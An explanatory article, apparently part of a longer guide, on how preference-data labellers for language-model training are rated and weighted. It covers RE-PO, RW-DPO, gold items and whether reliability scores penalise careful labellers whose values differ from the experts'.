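| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Ordinary DPO | RE-PO, η = 0.9 | RE-PO, η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

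Ordinary DPO trains the model most strongly on the labels that are least plausible under the model, which include many of the mistakes. RE-PO largely removes this effect when the labeller is unreliable. Cao and colleagues also claim that RE-PO reverses the direction of training for labels that are probably wrong, but by their formula this happens only if η is below 0.5. Above 0.5, w is larger than p, so training still moves the model slightly towards even a very implausible label.

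One UltraFeedback prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both responses began with the right number, but the one labeled as preferred went on to invent and answer more questions, while the rejected one added a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 4% that this preference label was right.

The main experiments used preference datasets built on UltraFeedback prompts, with no labeller identities. Cao and colleagues therefore treated all the labels as coming from one labeller, and RE-PO learned a single η for the whole dataset. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.3 to 7.0 points across DPO and three variants, each tested on a Mistral and a Llama model. Label smoothing, which assumes that every label has the same small chance of being wrong, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of method and model.

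The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral with DPO, also depended on starting η at 0.9. Starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave results between 30.9% and 31.4%, for less than half the gain.

The experiment on MultiPref is more relevant to rating people, because each of the 227 labellers had their own η. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama, and the gains were similar with a different language model as the judge. The only comparison was with ordinary DPO, and a single η for everyone had already helped on the other datasets, so the result doesn't show how much the individual values added.

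Reliability estimates also depend on the method. RGPO gave MultiPref's labellers an average reliability of 0.65, while RE-PO put most of the same people close to 1. RGPO averages a labeller's accuracy over three possible answers, one of which is a tie, so someone who guesses would get about 0.33. RE-PO starts everyone at a high value and lowers it when the model assigns their choices a low probability. Neither figure measures the share of gold items a labeller would get right.

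In a separate test, Cao and colleagues injected errors into copies of UltraFeedback and treated GPT-4o's choices as correct. RE-PO's estimated error rates closely followed the true rates with one or two simulated labellers. The test covered random errors, which are easier to recognise than mistakes the model also makes.

### RW-DPO: a reliability value for each comparison

RW-DPO also builds on the CrowdBT formula, but it gives each comparison, instead of each labeller, an unknown reliability w. A label with w = 1 counts as usual, one with w = 0.5 has no effect, and one with w = 0 counts as its opposite. Without a constraint, training could explain away any label it didn't fit by lowering w. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty. With u = −log w, the penalty is

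λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

Here λ and a are settings. The penalty is zero at w = 1, so labels that match the model's predictions, or conflict with them only mildly, keep their full weight. The penalty stops growing once w is small enough, so a label can be completely reversed. In the language-model experiment, the settings kept every w above 0.5, so RW-DPO weakened suspicious labels without reversing any.

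As the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%, RW-DPO's win rate against the model trained with DPO on unaltered labels went from 53.4% to 55.1%, while ordinary DPO's fell to 34.5%. A correction method given the true error rate averaged a 45.3% win rate. RW-DPO also won 52.8% of comparisons when no labels had been reversed, so repairing the injected errors can't be its only benefit.

RW-DPO corrected the reversed labels at about twice the rate expected by chance, while PLC-DPO, another recent method, spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. Yet their average win rates were nearly identical, at 54.1% and 54.0%. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the mistakes, because training less confidently on all the labels may help just as much.

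Finding mistakes one comparison at a time is hard in any case. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate for deciding whether a single label has been reversed. If the true scores differ by d, and reversal is as likely as not beforehand, it is

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The best possible test, which uses the true scores, is wrong about 5% of the time when the gap is 3 points and 27% of the time when it is 1 point. In the language-model experiment, RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the reversed labels and 11–13% of the correct ones. In a simulation where only clear-cut labels were reversed, it flagged 95% of the reversed labels and fewer than 1% of the others.

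A labeller's reliability is easier to judge from many labels than from one. When the two responses' scores differ by 1 point, an attentive person chooses the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and someone clicking at random chooses it 50% of the time. One choice barely distinguishes them, but over 200 pairs the expected totals are 146 and 100, and luck typically moves each total by only six or seven.

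### When every weight reaches the maximum

How a developer updates the scores also matters. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, tested a rule from a working system that sorts product names for price statistics. Its labellers do classification rather than preference labelling, deciding whether a product belongs in a category. Each labeller starts with a weight of 1. After each item, the weight rises by 0.1 if the labeller agreed with the weighted majority and falls by 0.1 if not, but it always stays between 0 and 2.

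The test used simulated labellers. Five were right 85–97% of the time, five 58–72% and two 35–50%. Both of the better groups typically ended with a weight of 2, the maximum. Anyone who agrees with the majority more than half the time will eventually reach it. Someone who agrees 90% of the time gains 0.08 per item on average and needs about 13 items, while someone who agrees 60% of the time gains 0.02 and needs about 50. After that, both have the same weight. A beta score would settle near 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second, giving log-odds weights of 2.2 and 0.4.

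With three votes per item, even the two worst labellers ended with weights of about 1.9, and the weighted vote was exactly as accurate as a plain majority vote. The majority was wrong on a fifth of the items, so labellers often gained weight for wrong answers. With seven votes, weighting raised accuracy by about two points. Dawid-Skene was six to seven points more accurate than the majority vote throughout.

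Beskorovainyi then trained classifiers on the combined labels. The table shows the F1 score of the more accurate type of classifier. F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Votes per item | Majority vote | Capped weights | Dawid-Skene | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
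| 5 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| 7 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.997 |

Better estimates of reliability improved the trained model here, but the task had right answers and the simulated labellers differed enormously. A simpler type of classifier gained less than one point from any of the methods.

### Would scores from gold items help?

None of these training experiments used gold items to rate labellers. RGPO and the retail rule rate people by their agreement with one another, and RE-PO rates them by their agreement with the model being trained. The results suggest that training less confidently on disputed or implausible labels helps, at least when another AI model judges the outcome. They don't show that a beta score from gold items improves a language model.

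Gold items could help most with errors that most labellers share. If the model learns such an error, RE-PO will lower the reliability of the few people who avoided it, and gold items that test for the error would raise it. A developer could combine the two kinds of evidence by adding a labeller's r right and s wrong gold answers to RE-PO's estimate:

η = (Σw + r + 1) / (N + r + s + 2)

where N is the number of ordinary labels and Σw is the sum of their estimated probabilities of being right. But ordinary labels can easily swamp the gold. Someone with 18 of 20 gold answers right has a beta score of 0.86. If the model finds their 200 ordinary labels 70% likely to be right on average, the combined estimate is 0.72. The developer would have to count each ordinary label as only a fraction of a gold answer, or fix η at the gold score.

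A direct test would train three models on the same labels. The first would treat all labellers as equally reliable, the second would use each labeller's gold score, and the third, a control, would use the gold scores shuffled among the labellers. If the model trained with the real scores beats the control, knowing who gave each label is useful. People should judge the final models, because a reward model may share the errors that the gold items are meant to correct.

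## What does the score measure when labellers hold different values?

If the gold set includes a contested item, careful labellers whose values differ from the experts' lose reputation for it, just as if they had misread the responses. After enough of these items, they end up with scores like those of labellers who aren't paying attention.

### Two labellers who score 58%

Amina and Jonas compare jokes that a language model has written. Comedy writers have set the gold answers, and most of the labellers share their taste. Amina belongs to a minority that dislikes jokes about religion, and her view is the opposite of the gold answer on 40% of the items. Like the other careful labellers, she reports her own view correctly 90% of the time and slips on the rest. She matches the gold on 90% of the items where she agrees with the experts, and on the 10% of the others where a slip happens to produce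 their answer:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Jonas shares the experts' taste but reads only one item in five. He gets 90% of those right and tosses a coin on the rest:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

After 100 gold items, each of the two labellers has about 58 right answers and a beta score of about 0.58. The score depends only on how many answers were right and wrong, not on why they missed an item, so it can't distinguish a careful labeller with minority values from a careless one with majority values. More gold answers would only make the developer more confident in the same score.

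Log-odds weighting then greatly reduces the minority's influence. A labeller who scores 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, and one who scores 0.58 gets 0.32. If people like Amina are 30% of the labellers and everyone else scores 0.9, the minority holds about 6% of the total weight. If labellers make no slips, a reward model trained with equal weights would score the two responses to a contested request 0.85 points apart, which corresponds to a 70–30 split. With log-odds weights, the gap would be about 2.8 points, as if 94% of labellers preferred the same response.

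Dismissing labellers who fail a test of gold items has a similar effect. If the test had 20 randomly chosen items and a pass mark of 14, about 80% of the minority would fail, compared with fewer than 1% of the majority. The minority would shrink from 30% of the team to about 8%.

This depends on how many gold items are contested. If the minority disagrees with the gold answers on a share d of the items, its members score 0.9 − 0.8d on average.

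| Gold items on which the minority differs | Average score | Log-odds weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 30% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 23% |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 17% |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |

Above 50% the weight turns negative, which would reverse careful votes.

Projects would fall in very different places in this table. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) describes a project that took its hidden checks from posts on which annotators from every country had agreed, which should keep d close to zero. Forum AI settles persistent disputes by majority vote, which would let contested items into its checks.

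### What is the labeller there to do?

Whether Amina has made mistakes beyond her slips depends on what the developer hired her to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles: a labeller can extend the developer's judgement, supply evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of a public.

When labellers extend the developer's judgement, as on the InstructGPT project, the right answer is whatever the developer would have said, so the developer can overrule any label it disagrees with. Gold items suit this role, and Coyne treats testing people against the developer's own gold labels as a clear sign that a project is using labellers this way. In this role, 58% is a poor score for both Amina and Jonas, because neither is applying the standard they were hired to apply.

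A labeller who supplies evidence gives the developer a reason to believe something, even if the developer initially disagreed. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. Coyne argues that developers usually know no more about such facts than labellers do. A gold answer therefore needs better support than the developer's opinion, and experts can provide it by running the code or checking the dose.

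The developer may instead want evidence of how beliefs or preferences are distributed in a community, and a labeller who honestly reports an uncommon view supplies part of that distribution. Coyne advises against using either gold labels or agreement scores in this case. An exception seems defensible when the developer asks labellers to predict what most people would find offensive, because a survey of the public could show who predicts well. But Amina would then have to report the majority's view instead of her own.

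When labellers act as an authority instead, their choices count because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions bind even people who disagree. A single labeller has no such authority, but a group might if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to respect its choices. Nobody can write a gold answer in advance, because the group's vote settles the question. If the developer dismisses members for disagreeing with its experts, the group no longer represents the public.

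The examples in this table are Coyne's.

| What the labeller contributes | Example | What can serve as gold | What a score of 58% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's judgement | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The developer's answer | The labeller isn't applying the developer's standard |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this advice on medication dosage correct? | An answer that someone has verified | The labeller often gets the facts wrong |
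| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Nothing, or a survey if labellers are predicting others' views | The labeller's views may differ from the experts' |
| A public's decision | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Nothing | The labeller may vote differently from the experts |

The developer hires the labellers, writes their instructions and can dismiss them, which is an obvious objection to giving them the authority role. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then leave them alone. A more practical difficulty is that few labelling teams are representative of anyone. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States are disproportionately white and young. A team with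 that makeup can't speak for the public, even if the developer never dismisses anyone.

The question labellers see has to match their role. If the developer asks which joke better fits its policy, Amina can set her own taste aside and match 90% of the gold answers, but if it asks which joke she prefers, her honest answers will match 58%. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that instructions like these leave people unsure whether to follow company policy, their own judgement or community standards. A gold score on such a project partly measures how well a labeller guessed which standard the experts had in mind.

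A developer could also mislead the public by selecting labellers who agree with its experts and then describing the finished model as reflecting what people prefer. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", because responsibility for the model's behaviour appears to pass to the labellers while the developer keeps control.

Gold items are legitimate when the labeller's job is to apply the developer's standard or to answer a question about a fact that experts have verified, as long as the labeller knows that this is the job.

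### The case against a single answer

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling published between 2020 and 2025. They argue that the field treats labellers as interchangeable instruments and judges them by past accuracy, speed and agreement with others. They call this mistake the "noisy sensor" fallacy. A thermometer that differs from the others is probably faulty, but a statistical model that treats people like thermometers will record a difference in outlook as an error. Dawid-Skene does this when it estimates one true answer per item, and so does a gold score on a contested item.

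Their review also describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because they can't afford a penalty. Under Elena's contract from the earlier payment example ($44 plus $8 for each of ten gold items matched), Amina would earn about $90 per batch by reporting her own view and $116 by predicting the experts'. If she predicts the experts' view, her score rises to 0.9 and she keeps her job, but the data no longer includes her own view, and nobody could tell this from the scores.

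This kind of review is more useful for identifying a pattern than for measuring how common it is. About three-quarters of the papers come from three conferences, two on human-computer interaction and collaborative work and one on fairness and accountability. Only 18 come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so criticism of labelling practices is probably more common in these papers than in the field as a whole.

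*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, by Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, traces part of the problem to the word "bias". In statistics, a labeller is biased if their answers differ systematically from the true value, which projects often take to be the group's average. In ordinary speech, a biased person is prejudiced. The paper argues that people who work with labels often confuse the two meanings, so a labeller who is merely far from the average seems prejudiced, when the average itself may reflect prejudice instead. For example, labellers are less likely to call a text in African-American English offensive if they know what dialect it is in, so someone who recognises the dialect without being told could be an outlier on a team that doesn't.

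That labeller resembles Tom in the Python example. One answer is better informed, and it would score well against a gold set if the experts included people who know the dialect. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues say projects seldom recruit for this kind of knowledge, because they recognise professional training as expertise but not personal experience.

Their other argument is harder to answer by finding better experts. Sometimes reasonable people fully understand the question and still disagree, and then no single correct answer exists. Amina and the comedy writers are equally well informed about jokes. Replacing the writers with people who share her views would raise her score and lower the scores of the current majority, without making anyone's work more careful.

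People can judge the same thing differently when asked whether it breaks a rule rather than whether it fits a description. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* cites an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that the outfit broke the code than that it had the forbidden features, perhaps because a violation has consequences for someone. If experts wrote gold answers to the descriptive question and labellers answered the question about rules, careful labellers would lose reputation even if they shared the experts' values.

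### The case for holding labellers to a standard

A developer has to decide how its model will behave. Coyne accepts that developers have a legitimate interest in how their products talk to users, particularly in style, and that leaving the decision to them makes clear who is responsible for any harm. Suppose the developer's policy allows jokes about religious customs but not jokes that demean believers. Amina may think the policy is wrong, but she can still tell which jokes it allows. The gold answer then records whether the policy allows the joke, so her own opinion of it is irrelevant.

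Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues use Röttger and colleagues' distinction between prescriptive labelling, in which people apply strict guidelines, and descriptive labelling, in which they give their own opinions. Disagreement in prescriptive labelling suggests that somebody misread the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and gold items help show which. In descriptive labelling, disagreement may be what the developer wanted to record.

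Defenders can also point out that spam is common. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets whose organisers had flagged 15% and 19% of the labellers for poor-quality work. Keeping everyone for the sake of diversity would mean keeping those people too. If 15% of labellers click at random on factual items that the others get right 90% of the time, overall accuracy falls to 84%.

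On contested items, though, the filter can do more harm than random clicking. If 30% of careful labellers hold a minority view, adding the same random clickers raises its recorded share to 33%, while log-odds weights based on Amina's gold set would cut it to 6%. Strict filtering is therefore much easier to justify on factual items than on contested ones.

Defenders of filtering also argue that much disagreement has nothing to do with values. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, attribute some of it to lapses of attention and unclear guidelines. They recommend practice rounds, short tasks, and pilot studies to find out why people disagree. Critics of filtering accept part of this. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues cite a study of machine translation in which detailed instructions raised agreement, and a survey in which over half of Mechanical Turk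 workers wanted more context on confusing tasks. The *Safe RLHF* and HelpSteer2 results suggest the same for preference data, although it is not known how much of the gain on HelpSteer2 came from clearer guidelines rather than from removing labellers and ratings.

Kraus and Kroll don't conclude that all disagreement is noise. They place tasks on a scale from things anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, to judgements that draw on personal beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. The middle of the scale covers patterns that guidelines can define fairly well, though some cases stay ambiguous. One project can include items from several points on the scale. If labellers are asked to find sentences that express a religious judgement, nearly all of them should reject "Easter is a Christian holiday" and select a sentence that ranks religions by peacefulness. Kraus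 and Kroll expect labellers to split over a sentence that pities some men and ends "Bless them!".

High agreement can also be a sign that guidelines are too rigid. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers worked hard to get consistent ratings of violence on television. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. If gold items had been based on that scheme, labellers who had learned it would have scored well above those who rated violence as ordinary viewers understand it.

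A policy can't settle everything. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. The model's reply should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing anxiety. But a full list of possible illnesses is frightening, and a soothing reply may be misleading. Labellers who accept all three principles can choose different replies because they rank the principles differently. Unless the policy also ranks them, the gold answer reflects the ranking of whoever wrote it.

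Buyl and colleagues compare labellers to judges, who also have to weigh general principles against one another in particular cases. In two safety datasets, one of them from Anthropic, they found that labellers had a great deal of discretion in doing this and often used it arbitrarily. Defenders of gold items can argue that the items should catch such arbitrary choices, while critics can reply that an expert's choice between conflicting principles may be no less arbitrary. The defenders' argument is strongest where the policy gives a clear answer that labellers could have worked out from the text.

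### How much do groups of labellers differ?

The 58% example assumes a minority whose members all share one view and differ from the experts on 40% of the items, but real groups are much less uniform.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to study how safety judgements vary between people. In its main part, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The 104 remaining raters consisted of 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people.

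Ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the ranking depended on the measure. By a standard measure of agreement between raters, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. By a measure of how concentrated each group's answers were, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. These results don't establish that one group finds more conversations unsafe than another. Each group had only 13 to 25 people, so a few unusual raters could also change the results, even though each person judged hundreds of conversations.

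In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited many more participants, 1,095 in the United States and Germany, and gave each much less to do. Each participant rated five responses to prompts about gender, scoring five qualities on a 5-point scale. The responses came from a model without safety filtering. The researchers then estimated the effect of each participant characteristic while holding the others constant.

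Their statistical model works with the odds of a higher rating, so the percentages they report are most plausibly changes in odds. The last column below translates each percentage into a change from the comparison group's chance of giving a particular rating or higher, assuming that chance is 50%.

| Group and comparison | Quality | Reported difference | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
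| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 20.9% lower | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Sensitivity | 58% higher | 61% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower | 37% |

These differences are real but moderate, and neither politics nor ethnicity had a significant effect on ratings of toxicity. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups, far below the 0.67 that Forum AI requires of its experts. Ali and colleagues also report that people disagreed on 85% of the responses, but this counts any difference on the scale, even one between a 4 and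 a 5.

Knowing who a labeller is helps to predict their answer. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a language model to predict how offensive individual people would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. With only the text, its predictions were off by 0.88 points on average. Adding either the person's demographic details or their answers to a survey about online content reduced this to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. This improvement shows that not all disagreement came from random clicking. Still, most of the error remained, and a few survey questions helped as much as demographic details that included race, gender and political views. Demographic groups are therefore only a rough guide to who holds which values.

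Differences between labellers can carry over to the trained model. Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups, then had GPT-4o-mini score the outputs. Models trained on women's feedback produced slightly less toxic responses than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. For comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to no training.

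How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose feedback they used. Keeping every rating gave that reduction of 0.242, averaging the ratings of each response gave 0.229, and taking the majority's rating gave 0.158. Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed gave 0.039, though it also discarded most of the data. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. However, a single AI judge, which the researchers checked against human experts, decided what counted as toxic. The experiment therefore shows that dissenting ratings helped the models meet one standard of toxicity, but not that the models served people with different standards.

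### Do gold items remove people with minority views?

A group can differ from others in its average rating without scoring worse on gold items. Suppose experts label half the gold items toxic. Women call 80% of those toxic and 20% of the rest, so they match 80% of the gold answers. If men's odds of calling anything toxic are 18% lower, they call about 77% of the toxic items toxic and 17% of the others. They lose some matches on the toxic items but gain almost as many on the rest, so they also score about 80%. If four-fifths of the gold items were toxic, men would score 78%. A difference in strictness of this size would barely lower a group's score on a balanced gold set. The large losses in the 58% example arise only when people disagree about which items are worse, rather than about how strict to be.

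*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual annotators' labels in a sentiment dataset with the combined labels of all annotators. White annotators had an average agreement score of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and politics weren't significant. Scores varied widely within both racial groups, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a cutoff that removed 10% of the White annotators would remove about 15% of the Black annotators. The study didn't apply such a cutoff. Because the combined labels came from the annotators themselves, groups with more members had more influence on the standard.

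Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested three methods of filtering labellers. They used the main DICES data and a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers gave opinions about their working lives, because both datasets still contained the labels of known spammers. With each method, they ranked everyone and removed people from the bottom up. The first method was average kappa with the other labellers. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is related to Dawid-Skene and estimates how often each person gives the true answer instead of spamming.

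The methods were poor at finding spammers. Calling nobody a spammer is right for 85% of the people in DICES and 81% of those in the survey. No method beat that on the survey. On DICES, kappa and MACE beat it slightly when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of people. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer.

As the filters removed more people, the remaining answers generally became less varied, most of all with CrowdTruth. Once they removed more than about 5% of people, all the methods also moved the average label further from the average among genuine labellers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues conclude that such filters often remove people who disagree instead of spammers. This is the closest evidence on the worry about Amina, but the filters compared labellers with one another, not with gold items.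 A gold filter could do less damage if experts choose clear items, or more if the experts hold minority views.

There is a fair amount of evidence that groups of labellers differ, and a little evidence that agreement-based filters remove dissenters. No published study appears to show that a filter based on gold items removed members of one group more often than members of another. That may only be because nobody has looked, since developers rarely publish records of the people they dismissed. Even those records would leave out labellers who conform to keep their jobs.

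Researchers could run a first test with DICES, which includes 104 raters' answers and demographic details, along with an expert's safety rating of every conversation. They could score each rater against the expert and compare the groups. The experts also classed about a fifth of the conversations as debatable in their degree of harm, so researchers could check whether any gap between groups disappears when those are left out. Comparing average scores would be more informative than counting how many raters would be dismissed. With 25 people in each of two groups, failure rates of 10% and 30% would mean only two or three failures in one group and seven or eight in the other, a difference that chance could plausibly produce.

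## Can carelessness be told apart from disagreement?

Amina and Jonas both match 58% of the gold answers. Amina misses the rest because her taste differs from the experts', and Jonas because he rarely reads the jokes. Other checks would tell them apart. If they labelled the same jokes again next month, Amina would mostly repeat her choices and Jonas would not. Amina can also explain her taste, and other labellers share it. Researchers have built methods on each of these differences, but every method misjudges some labellers.

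### Keeping gold away from contested items

The simplest remedy is to score people only on items whose answers are factual or follow from the instructions. Amina is right on 90% of such items, and Jonas is still right on 58%. A 20-item test of this kind would therefore fail most people like Jonas and almost nobody like Amina.

Gold scores can help tell carelessness from disagreement if people take as much care over contested items as over settled ones. Someone who enjoys checking code but finds jokes tedious could get a high gold score and still click through the jokes at random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues state that even people who passed attention checks and rated clear items consistently were inconsistent elsewhere.

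A developer can reduce this risk with settled items that look like contested ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found chatbot replies that repeated the user's message word for word. Nobody's values would lead them to prefer such a reply, yet one person gave the same reply 91 points out of 100 and then 50. If a developer pairs a repeated message with a real answer to a question about religion, any attentive labeller will choose the real answer, whatever they believe.

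Another option is to accept a range of answers. Suppose ten experts rate a joke on a 7-point scale and their ratings run from 3 to 6. The developer then marks a labeller wrong only for answering 1, 2 or 7. Labellers aren't penalised for honest disagreement within the range, but someone who clicks at random passes four times in seven, and someone who always answers 4 passes every time. If the item has only two options and the experts split, both answers are acceptable and every labeller passes. The range also depends on who the experts are. Ten comedy writers with the same taste would produce a narrow range, and the developer would mark Amina wrong.

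### Asking the same question twice

A developer can also show labellers the same pair twice and check whether their answers match. Suppose Amina reports her own view 90% of the time. Her two answers will then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Suppose Jonas is equally reliable on the items he reads, but each time he reads only a random one in five and guesses on the rest. His answers will match only 51% of the time. With 20 repeated pairs and a pass mark of 14 matches, about 5% of people like Amina would fail and about 7% of people like Jonas would pass. This check doesn't require gold answers, so the developer can use contested items.

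Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. Each repeat should come after at least 20 other items, preferably in a different session. Someone who labels 200 items would see only ten repeats at 5%, so people who label fewer items need a higher rate. In their example, repeating 5% of the items in a project that costs $5,000 adds $250.

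The test works only if careful people have settled preferences to report, and they often lack them on political questions. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people's answers to the same question, months apart, were barely related. Even a thoughtful labeller may be close to indifferent. Someone who would choose A over B 75% of the time matches their own earlier answer only 62.5% of the time. A developer should therefore compare people on the same repeated pairs, or on pairs of similar difficulty.

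Showing the same pair twice with the sides swapped catches people who always click on the left, but not people who always pick the longer response or who have misread the scale and treat 1 as the best rating.

### The 2026 inconsistency study

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't record preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of label:

- non-attitudes, from people with no view on the matter
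- constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind
- measurement artefacts, such as ratings from people who misunderstood the task
- genuine preferences

They looked for these in two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were.

The researchers first counted how often one person's scores for very similar items differed by at least 15 points. Their main table gives 20% of 683 pairs for PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs for PluriHarms. However, a robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives 55% of 43,933 pairs for PRISM, so its rate is unclear.

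In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. This classification depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could hold a stable preference about the content. The researchers also examined only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall.

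Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared prompts with similar meanings. Across three pairs that they considered equivalent, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. The rate was 5% for two questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for two requests about tampering with a nuclear reactor. One reactor request mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown, and their average scores differed by 15 points. Such a shift in the whole group's average is more likely to reflect a real effect of the wording than carelessness alone.

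To compare people, the researchers calculated an inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts,

inconsistency ratio = variance of their ratings within the theme / average variance of the same number of their ratings chosen at random

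A ratio near 0 means the person rates everything in the theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means their ratings vary as much within the theme as across all prompts. Most people's average ratio was below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad labellers.

People with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than people with above-median ratios. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out people with high ratios changed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

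The appendix describes a simulation in which five people were drawn for each prompt and their majority decided whether it was labeled harmful, with a cutoff of 50 points. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing all five from the low-ratio half changed 17 labels, and drawing them from the high-ratio half changed 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%.

### Did the filter remove noise or people?

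The inconsistency ratio can't tell carelessness from disagreement, because it doesn't compare two answers to the same question. Suppose Sofia and Farid each rate 20 prompts. Fifteen are harmless, and both rate them 0. The other five are about self-harm. Two ask how to help a friend at risk, and three ask for dangerous instructions. Sofia thinks a chatbot should avoid the subject, so she rates all five 90. Farid rates the two about helping a friend 10 and the three asking for dangerous instructions 90.

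Sofia and Farid would both give exactly the same scores a month later. Yet Sofia's ratio for the theme is 0, while Farid's is about 1.8, a value Ghafouri and colleagues would interpret as pronounced instability. Farid is also more permissive, so removing people like him would raise the average harm rating, as the filter did in PluriHarms, without removing any noise.

Noise could produce the same pattern. Random ratings don't depend on the theme, so they push the ratio towards 1. They also average about 50, which lowers the mean of anyone whose careful ratings average more than that. The reported results fit either explanation, or a mixture of both.

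Even so, the ratio seems a poor way to judge individuals. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variance in the ratio, and stable differences between people for only about a ninth. Demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predict the ratio. So the filter probably didn't remove a particular demographic group, but it may have removed people with a more permissive standard.

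The simulation also lacks a control that removes a random half of the labellers. A better test would show the same people some of the prompts twice. If people with high ratios give the same scores both times, the filter is removing a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

### Comparing labellers with people like them

People with an uncommon view still agree with others who share it. If both answers are equally common overall, Amina's kappa with another member of her minority is 0.64. Her kappa with a majority labeller is only 0.13, the same as Jonas's. But Jonas's kappa with members of the minority is about 0.03, so he agrees little with either group.

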